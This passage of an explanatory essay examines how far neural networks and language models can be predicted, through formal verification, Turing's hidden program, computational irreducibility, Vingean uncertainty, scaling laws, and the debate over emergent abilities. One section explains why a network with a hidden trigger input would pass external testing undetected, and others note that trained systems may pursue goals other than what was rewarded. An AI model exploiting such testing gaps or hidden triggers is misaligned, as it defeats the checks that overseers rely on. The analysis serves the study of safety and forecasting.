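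Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network took in the distance, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft and recommended either a turn or no change of course. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover a continuous range of distances and angles. With 300 ReLUs, each network had up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Reluplex proved one property for 41 of the networks, using about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that, in the specified situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, 42 of the networks would never report a clear path. For another property it found a counterexample, an input on which the network gave the wrong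 advice, and the designers planned to retrain that network.

These proofs predict the network's behaviour on infinitely many inputs without running it on each one, so the theorem does not rule out useful verification. They have a small caveat, because the program rounded its numbers and Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that rounding never affected a result. But these networks have only 300 units, while large language models have millions. The designer also has to state the property in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs, which is easy for "the other aircraft is directly ahead" and very hard for "the advice is dangerous". Even with aircraft, one property failed on 35 networks, and the designers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable.

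### Turing's hidden program

A designer can at least read the weights, but someone who sees only a machine's replies has much less to go on. Turing showed this with a small program on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

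Turing was answering people who held that humans cannot be machines because no complete set of laws describes their behaviour. He asked how anyone could know that no such laws exist. If observation were sure to find any such laws, it should also be able to uncover the rules of a simple machine within a reasonable time, say a thousand years, but his program suggested that it could not.

There are 10<sup>16</sup> possible sixteen-figure inputs, counting those that start with zeros. Someone who questioned the machine without a break for Turing's thousand years would see about 16 billion replies, covering about one input in 630,000. They could not list every reply in a table, so they would have to work out the rule.

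About twenty replies could give the observer enough information to identify the program. If each unit of storage held one binary digit, there would be 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible programs, and each sixteen-figure reply carries up to 53 bits. The observer would then lack only the computing power to search through some 10<sup>301</sup> candidates. Turing's challenge therefore depends on there being no quicker way to find the program, which he did not prove.

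Cryptographers have since made the point precise, because they want ciphers with exactly this property. They publish the method and keep only a short key secret, and an attacker who has seen many inputs and outputs should still be unable to predict the next output. They define success through a contest. A tester with limited computing time can send inputs to a box, which contains either the keyed function or a list of truly random replies, and then has to guess which it is. The tester's advantage is

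Pr(guesses "keyed" when it is keyed) − Pr(guesses "keyed" when it is random)

and the function counts as *pseudorandom* if this is negligible for every such tester. Anyone who could predict its replies to new inputs would win the contest easily, since nobody can predict the random list. Whether such functions exist remains unproven, and a proof that they do would also show that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. But people have attacked the best ciphers for decades without breaking them.

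If these functions exist, short deterministic programs can be unpredictable in practice to anyone who sees only their replies. An observer may not be able to tell that the machine is deterministic. Turing remarked that a machine could seem to make random choices when it was using the digits of pi.

The cipher example does not show that learning machines are equally hard to predict, because cipher designers try to remove every pattern an observer could use, whereas training rewards a language model for reproducing the patterns in text. That is why Zhou and colleagues could forecast fairly well which questions a model would answer correctly. Someone with the cipher's key can also predict every reply, and a designer with the model's weights is in the same position.

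The argument does, however, limit what testing from outside can guarantee. If a network behaves well unless its input contains one particular sixteen-figure number, a tester who tried numbers at Turing's rate for a thousand years would have about one chance in 630,000 of finding it. A perfect test record would therefore be almost no evidence about whether such a number existed.

### No short cut

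A designer who knows a system's rules may still have no quick way to work out what it will do. Adding the numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes a million steps, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the total at once. For many processes, nobody knows a formula like that. In the Game of Life, for example, a live cell on a grid survives each step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. One pattern of five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable and repeating shapes, and people learned this by running it.

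The philosopher Mark Bedau gave such cases a name in 1997. A large-scale feature of a system is *weakly emergent*, in his account, if someone can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and its conditions, but only by simulation. Nothing about the feature is mysterious, since the rules fully determine it. (The "emergent abilities" of language models are a different idea, to do with the size of the model.)

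The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running it. For most processes that people call irreducible, the only evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut. That is decent evidence when many people have looked, but someone may still find one.

A contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) claims that most processes are unpredictable because there are too few short cuts for predicting them. Something close to this is true of binary strings. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* digits, but so few short descriptions that fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten digits shorter than itself. But a random string is a poor model of a trained network, which its designers trained because the data had regularities to find. The same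 contribution adds that a person who could predict her own actions could deliberately do the opposite. This is a problem only for forecasts that reach whoever they are about, and a designer can keep her forecast from the system.

In August 2024, Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* applied the idea of computational irreducibility to learning. He trained systems much simpler than neural networks, whose every step he could display, and found that they could still learn. In his view, training succeeds by fitting together lumps of irreducible computation that happen to work. If he is right about large networks too, a designer who looks inside one may find no tidy mechanism that explains its success. His minimal models show that learning does not need a tidy mechanism, but they don't establish how much tidy mechanism a large network trained on human language contains.

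Irreducibility also matters less once a network exists, because running it takes little compute. If the designer wants to know how a chatbot will answer a particular question, she can ask it, even if there is no quicker method. Irreducibility is a much bigger obstacle before training, when she would have to complete the whole training run to learn the result. It is also a problem when she can't supply the input in advance, for example because it depends on how thousands of customers will react to the system's earlier answers.

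A forecaster may not need the details, though. Nobody can follow the 10<sup>22</sup> or so molecules in a small balloon, but an engineer can calculate the pressure from the temperature, volume and amount of gas. Yampolskiy quotes a finding by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld that irreducible processes can be predictable at a coarser level of description. They studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life. They grouped the cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that works on the blocks alone. If summarising the starting grid and running the simpler rule gives the same result as running the detailed system and then summarising it, the forecaster can ignore the details from the start.

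So an irreducible process can have predictable summaries, but they may not include the ones somebody wants. A gas's pressure is steady because it averages over an enormous number of molecules that are much alike and move almost independently. A learning machine's average loss is also an average, over a huge amount of text, but its failures may not be independent of one another. If each of 10,000 requests has an independent 1% chance of failure, the designer can expect 100 failures, give or take about 10. If instead there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes every request fail, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000.

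### Predicting a better player

One argument for a limit on prediction comes from chess and doesn't depend on how long a calculation is. If a weak player could predict every move a champion would make, she could play those moves herself and be as strong as the champion. She is not that strong, so she can't predict them all. The idea goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers felt an "opaque wall" across the future when they tried to imagine minds greater than their own.

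Yet the weak player can predict that she will lose. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives that name to this combination of less confidence about what a more capable agent will do and more confidence about how things will end. The Elo rating system, which chess players use to compare their strength, shows how large the difference can be. If a player has a rating advantage of *D* points, her expected score per game is

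*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. For an advantage of 400 points this gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games that might mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The calculation uses only the two ratings and none of the moves.

Suppose a forecaster typically gives a 25% chance to the move the stronger player then makes. Each move has a surprisal of 2 bits, so forty moves total 80 bits. If we ignore draws, the result of the game has an average surprisal of only 0.44 bits. The result becomes harder to forecast as the players become more equal, and at equal ratings the formula gives 0.5. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost its first match against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the second by a single point, so its programmers could not have been very sure of the outcome either time.

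Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, showed in 2008 that confidence about who will win a chess game does not come from forecasts of the individual moves. He imagined estimating, for any position, the probability of each move Kasparov might make, and then playing a computer that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast for the next move would be the same against either opponent, but he would lose to Kasparov and easily beat the computer. If Kasparov made a move that seemed unlikely, Yudkowsky would suspect a good reason that he had missed, whereas the same move from the computer would probably be a blunder.

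Yudkowsky knows that Kasparov wants to win at chess and is good at it. In a sequel on Read the Sequences, he compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he expects to arrive because he trusts his friend. A passenger who mistook a skilled kidnapper for a taxi driver would be equally unable to predict the turns, and would also be wrong about the destination. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written it in, whereas a designer who trains a system knows what she rewarded, which may not be what the system ended up pursuing.

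Yampolskiy develops the argument from skill into a proof that a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, is unpredictable. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition. At most, this rules out predicting all of its decisions. Even a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen when it is safe, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can be better than random.

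The proof also fails to show that predicting a system's decisions requires being as smart as the system, because a predictor may have a copy of it. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue in the same state can enter the position, wait, and read off its move. She can then play as well as Deep Blue while she has the copy, but she is no smarter than before. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by limiting the claim to prediction "without machine aid". The limit matters a great deal because designers of learning machines usually have both the weights and computers to run them on. However, a copy needs the same input as the original, and if the system makes random choices, the copy shows only what it is likely to do. Running the copy may also be dangerous if it can act on the world during the test.

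Extra time can also make up for some lack of skill. A club player who spends a week on a position may find the move that a master chose in ten seconds. But if the master's move was a mistake, she may fail to predict it because she finds a better one. For the same reason, a grandmaster often can't predict a beginner's blunders. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough for an ordinary adult to play perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't surprise her with a better move.

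Surprise does not always grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence, though Yampolskiy also suggests this as a rule of thumb. In a position with 37 legal moves, a forecaster who knows nothing about chess can give each move the same probability, and her surprisal will be log<sub>2</sub> 37, or about 5.2 bits, however strong the player is.

Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible does not follow from the proof. Safety requires ruling out the harmful things a system might do, and people can sometimes do this without knowing which harmless thing it will choose. Katz and colleagues ruled out a false all-clear without predicting every turn the networks would recommend. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice who cannot imagine a chess program's moves still knows that it won't reach out and knock over the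 board. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes as a critic of Vinge, similarly proposes using the laws of physics to rule out some of what a far more capable AI might do.

Such exclusions get weaker as a system gains more ways to act. The chess program can't upset the board because it has no arm, but the designer of a program that can send email and run code on other computers has far more actions to rule out. Being confident that the program will reach its goal doesn't help much, because that forecast leaves out whatever else it does on the way. For example, Yudkowsky can be sure that his friend will get him to the airport without knowing how many red lights the friend will run.

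## How well can performance be forecast before training?

Designers can often forecast a language model's loss closely before they train it, but they are much worse at forecasting its score on a particular test. They make forecasts because a large training run is so expensive that they can usually afford only one. To do this, they train many small models, look for a pattern in the results, and extend it to the size they want.

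### A formula for loss

A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to the results of such runs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss of language models falls along a smooth curve as the models grow, over many orders of magnitude. The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with over 16 billion. (Nearly all of a model's parameters are its weights.) The training texts ran from 5 billion to 500 billion *tokens*, the word-pieces into which a language model divides text. Their formula is

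*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

where *L* is the final loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain of the next word in human writing. The term with *N* is a penalty for the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is a penalty for its limited training. *A* and *B* set how large these penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink.

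The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/(1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.28</sup> ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

This loss uses natural logarithms and equals about 2.8 bits per token. On average, the model's uncertainty about the next token is about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

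A designer can also use the formula to divide a fixed computing budget between size and data. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so doubling the model and halving the text keeps the amount of computation about the same. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. Guided by the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar computing budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

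Kaplan's team had recommended that, given ten times the computing power, developers make the model 5.5 times larger and the text 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both by a factor of about 3.2. Both teams had extrapolated carefully from smaller models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that later researchers traced the disagreement to technical details, such as whether to count the parameters that turn words into numbers and how long to warm up the training. By then, several companies had trained very large models on too little text.

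Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit also contained a mistake. They estimated the best balance of size and data in three ways, and the estimate from the formula differed from the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours on a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also introduced error, raising the data penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

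For the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the old and new constants give these results:

| Constants | *E* | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

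The printed and corrected constants give nearly the same total loss, but they differ on how much further it could fall. With unlimited parameters and text, a designer could still lower the loss by 0.25 according to the printed constants, but by only 0.16 according to the corrected ones. The best ratio of text to parameters at Chinchilla's scale also changes, from about 70 tokens per parameter under the original fit to about 20 under the corrected one, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. So a formula can forecast well near the data it was fitted to and still mislead a designer who extends it far beyond that data.

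Hoffmann and colleagues had fewer than 500 training runs, but they reported a confidence interval so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it would have taken about 600,000 runs to justify. Fitting five constants to noisy results still depends partly on judgment. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the usual method starts from a grid of guesses and keeps the best fit, and that the choice of grid is entirely a rule of thumb. The original grid contains 4,500 starting points. The main recommendation seems safe, though, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* altered the original analysis in various ways and found that it held up.

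Extrapolating from very small models would take even less compute, but many researchers have found it unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning. Tuning means choosing settings called hyperparameters, such as how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

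Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A designer who tunes too little will therefore underestimate how well her small models can perform, and the curve she extrapolates from them will partly reflect bad settings. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound when designers extrapolate the loss. Their largest model is also tiny by commercial standards.

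### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. The company fitted the curve

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. Every model used for the fit had at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at any partial results, and the final loss landed almost exactly on the curve. The text it used to measure the loss was its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

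Few customers care about a model's loss on OpenAI's code, so the company also forecast something closer to a useful ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems in Python, and the pass rate for a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that, for suitable groups of problems,

−average(log pass rate) = α*C*<sup>−*k*</sup>

with positive constants α and *k*. If extra computing lowers the left-hand side from 2 to 0.5, for example, the typical pass rate (strictly, the geometric mean) rises from 14% to 61%. This time the small models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

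OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its published graph shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

This is an impressive result, but OpenAI left out the problems where a forecast would have been most valuable. It could use the formula only on problems that small models solved often enough for it to measure their pass rates, so a designer can't use this method to predict whether a large model will do something that small models never do. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Models had been getting worse at it as they grew, so extending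 the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did very well.

The GPT-4 Technical Report cites competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, data, training method and the computing power used to train it. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat OpenAI's forecast of the model's performance. They also have to take OpenAI's word for when it made the predictions, because it published them together with the results.

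### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models combine predictable loss with unpredictable abilities, inputs and outputs. They compared this to weather, where a forecaster can know the average temperature for July without knowing whether it will rain on the 14th.

Loss is averaged over all the text, and an ability may affect very little of it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in every 100,000, and a larger model masters it completely, so its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The overall loss falls by only 0.00005, and a designer watching it would not notice that the model had learned the skill.

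Ganguli and colleagues took their examples from published results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The full Gopher model scored 60%.

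Ganguli and colleagues argue that designers can't try every input, so they test only the abilities they think of testing. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 to play a storyteller, and players found that with the right prompts they could get it to discuss anything. Ganguli and colleagues also had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They think nobody should build such an application, but they used it to illustrate how a harmful ability could go unnoticed in a model made for other purposes. Scaling laws don't solve this problem, because a designer has to identify an ability before she can plot a curve for it. The same is true of dispositions, such as the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

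Outputs are unpredictable in a more ordinary way. Even when a designer knows the model, the topic and the task, she may not know whether a reply will be offensive.

Ganguli and colleagues thought it was dangerous that a model's loss is predictable while its abilities are not. Predictable loss makes it less risky to invest in larger models, so companies keep building them, but the unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what will happen when they release one.

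In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the sudden abilities "emergent". They define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it "by simply extrapolating" the smaller models' performance. On a graph, performance stays near random guessing as models grow, then rises steeply. They list dozens of examples, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

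Techniques can be emergent too, helping only larger models. Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering made them better at mathematical word problems only when they had about 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but helped one with 68 billion. A designer who tried either technique on a small model would reasonably have concluded that it was useless.

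GPT-3's designers misjudged what its design could do. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of recognizing whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The designers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model of the same general type as GPT-3, and with 540 billion parameters it beat chance without that change.

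Wei and colleagues noted that better data might make an ability appear in a smaller model, so they did not claim that an ability needs some fixed scale. They checked six of their examples and found that the loss on the correct answers had been improving even while the scores stayed at the level of guessing. They could not use this to predict when the scores would rise, but it was an early sign that the scores were missing some of the improvement.

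### Partial credit

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that researchers had created the sudden jumps by their choice of metric. They assume that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows. The probability *p* of getting a single token right then rises smoothly as well. But if an answer has *k* tokens and counts only when all of them are right, and if errors are independent,

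probability of a correct answer = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

Take an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then climbs. On a test of 100 questions, a model at the top of the table would have about a 90% chance of scoring exactly zero, and researchers would conclude that it lacked the ability entirely.

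Multiple-choice tests can produce a sudden jump in scores even when answers are one word long. Suppose a question has two options, and models of increasing size give the right one probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55. If a model gets a point for giving the right option the higher probability, the models score 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which here squares the distance between that probability and 1, improves gradually from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20.

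Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3 models doing arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how performance is measured. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement with size looked smooth. When they kept the strict metric but added many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They then reviewed the abilities claimed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, one for multiple choice and one for exactly matching text. This figure is more informative because BIG-Bench often scores a test in several ways. Switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in one family of models, Google's LaMDA. They also produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough metric.

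The argument explains many of the published graphs. Designers can also apply it by extrapolating a smooth quantity and converting the result into the score they care about. But Schaeffer went too far when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei gives a good reply to the claim that sudden jumps in ability are an artefact of measurement. He points out that people who use a language model for arithmetic want the right answer, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Similarly, a bank that uses language models to fill in ten-token account numbers will find that they go from nearly useless to fairly useful over a small range of model sizes. This change matters to the bank because the strict metric, which counts only fully correct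 answers, measures what it needs.

Converting a smooth forecast into a strict one also magnifies its errors. If a designer forecasts a per-token accuracy of 0.95 and the truth is 0.97, she is two points out, but the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is 0.74 when she expected 0.60. The problem gets worse for longer tasks. If a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a success rate of 0.99 per step gives 0.37 for the whole job, and 0.999 gives 0.90. A designer would need to forecast the rate per step very precisely to know whether her system could do the job. These calculations also treat errors as independent, which real errors are not. A model may notice a mistake and correct it, or one mistake may cause several more.

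Sometimes the underlying quantity itself rises fairly steeply. On three-digit addition, successive GPT-3 models scored under 1%, then 8%, then 80%. If every answer had three independent digits, those scores would correspond to accuracies per digit of under 22%, then 43%, then 93%. Partial credit makes the rise look much gentler, but the jump from 43% to 93% is still large, and the formula for whole answers can't be used to predict where it will happen. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly complained to Quanta Magazine that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a sudden improvement. Alex Tamkin, then at Anthropic, added that some jumps remain even with one-step answers and continuous metrics.

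### The luck of a training run

Some of the remaining jumps may come from chance. A number called the *seed* determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Researchers who study scaling usually train one model at each size, so they cannot tell how much their results depend on the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition, using hundreds of random seeds at each model size. The training examples had numbers of up to 35 digits, and the models were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models doing well and others failing, although they differed only in their seeds. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. But following a single seed across sizes might show a sudden jump, because one model happened to land in the lower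 cluster and the next in the upper.

Schaeffer and colleagues would suspect that the metric produced the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously. The clusters remained. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a small existing model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values. They did this 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one cluster of copies stayed near zero and another scored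 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10%.

This is weaker evidence about large models than the addition experiment is about small ones. Each copy kept most of its original training, and much of the difference between the clusters came from whether the model had learned to produce a valid answer, which is a modest ability. But it suggests that the randomness is not limited to toy problems.

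If an ability depends on the random seed used in training, a designer has to forecast both the probability that the model will gain it and how well the model will perform if it does. Suppose 60% of seeds lead to a model that scores 90% and the rest to one that scores 5%. The average score is 56%, but a forecast of 56% would be wrong for every model. The best forecast gives the two outcomes probabilities of 60% and 40%, and its average surprisal is 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. More data on smaller models would not remove that uncertainty. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the uncertainty shrank as models grew, because nearly all the larger ones succeeded, so it matters most when a model is only just big enough for the task. However, some changes were sudden even across all seeds, since no model with fewer than three layers could add the longer numbers and some with three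 layers could.

### How often a trend can be trusted

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to measure how common irregular trends are. They went back to an earlier study of 46 tests and asked how often a model's score followed a simple curve,

*y* = *a*e<sup>*cx*</sup> + *b*

where *y* is the score, *x* measures how well the model predicts a sample of text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, or rose and fell, or jumped, or were too noisy to show a trend.

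The text used to measure loss also mattered. When loss was measured on C4, a large collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and models trained on a rival dataset followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed clearly better. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which dataset looked better. A designer who used such a graph to choose her training data could pick either dataset depending on which text was used to measure loss, a detail that hardly anyone would think to question.

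The 39% is not the chance that a forecast about a commercial model will fail or succeed. Irregular trends partly result from small models and narrow ranges. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, while another study that covered a wider range did find one. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods may make these forecasts more reliable. But their count shows that a smooth curve for one test does not imply a smooth curve for the next.

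Researchers have found that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and architecture. The newer paper on small-scale experiments uses this finding to compare designs with little compute. A designer can then track one variable, the loss, instead of many, but she still has to know what abilities come with a loss that no model has yet reached.

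A designer could also forecast performance separately for each group of similar questions, as OpenAI did with HumanEval. The ratings of question demands that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used to predict individual successes offer a more principled way to group questions. But their forecaster learns from a system's past answers, so it can't be used until the system exists. To use the ratings before training, a designer would have to work out how success at each level of demand changes with scale, and check the forecast against a larger model.

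### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for loss describe *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and for several years they had no comparable formula for it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, propose one after experiments that took over 400,000 hours of processor time. The share of problems that a model solves after training with computing power *C* is

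*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling it approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the computing power at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. (*A* and *B* are unrelated to the constants in the formula for loss.) An S-shaped curve makes sense because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

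Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and set aside 1,000 problems to measure its progress. They fitted a curve to its results from the first 50,000 processor-hours, leaving out the erratic beginning, and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the curve closely. For a larger model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 processor-hours and extended it to 45,000, again successfully.

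These forecasts are less ambitious than OpenAI's for GPT-4. The designers had already completed half of the first run and about a third of the second, and a curve that is flattening out is easy to extend. In an invented example, a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with *B* = 1 and *C*<sub>mid</sub> at 10,000 hours. It reaches 55% after 50,000 hours and 57.3% after 100,000, so someone who predicted at 50,000 hours that it would make no further progress would be off by just over two points. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the main result concerns in-distribution performance.

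The formula is probably more useful for comparing training methods early on. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods look better at first but have lower ceilings, which a designer might discover by fitting the curve before committing to a long run. But the ceiling can depend on very small choices. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, so a forecast that was correct for the original software could be nine points too low after someone fixes a rounding problem.

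*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler one, in which success rises by the same amount every time computing power is multiplied by a fixed factor. Both fit the observed results extremely well. Extended to as much as twice the computing power, they gave very reliable forecasts for mathematics and for average scores, but the forecasts for coding and planning varied more. The two curves must eventually diverge, since one levels off and the other would pass 100%. According to the paper, the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford, so early results often cannot show which curve is right. The ceiling, which a designer would most like to know, is therefore the hardest constant to estimate.

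### Human forecasters

People also forecast test scores without a formula for the particular model. In August 2021, forecasters in a contest organised by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt predicted the best scores that anyone would achieve by mid-2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best system scored 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, but Chinchilla scored 67.5%.

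A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute had a similar result over a longer period. The participants included AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their systems had reached that standard, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected and ten years earlier than the median superforecaster had.

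These misses all go in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence of a general bias than they look. Two of the three concern mathematics, and one burst of progress in reasoning could make many forecasters wrong on many questions at once. The comparison with formulas is also unfair to human forecasters. OpenAI knew how much computing power it would use to train GPT-4 and had a set of similar smaller models, while an outside forecaster has to guess who will train what, how much they will spend, and whether anyone will invent a better method in the meantime.

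Most of the improvement on MATH came from a better method. Google trained PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text, had it write out its reasoning, and chose the most common answer from many attempts. A scaling law for PaLM's loss would not have accounted for any of these changes. Nor could anyone have learned from small models how much written reasoning would help, because it had not helped them at all.

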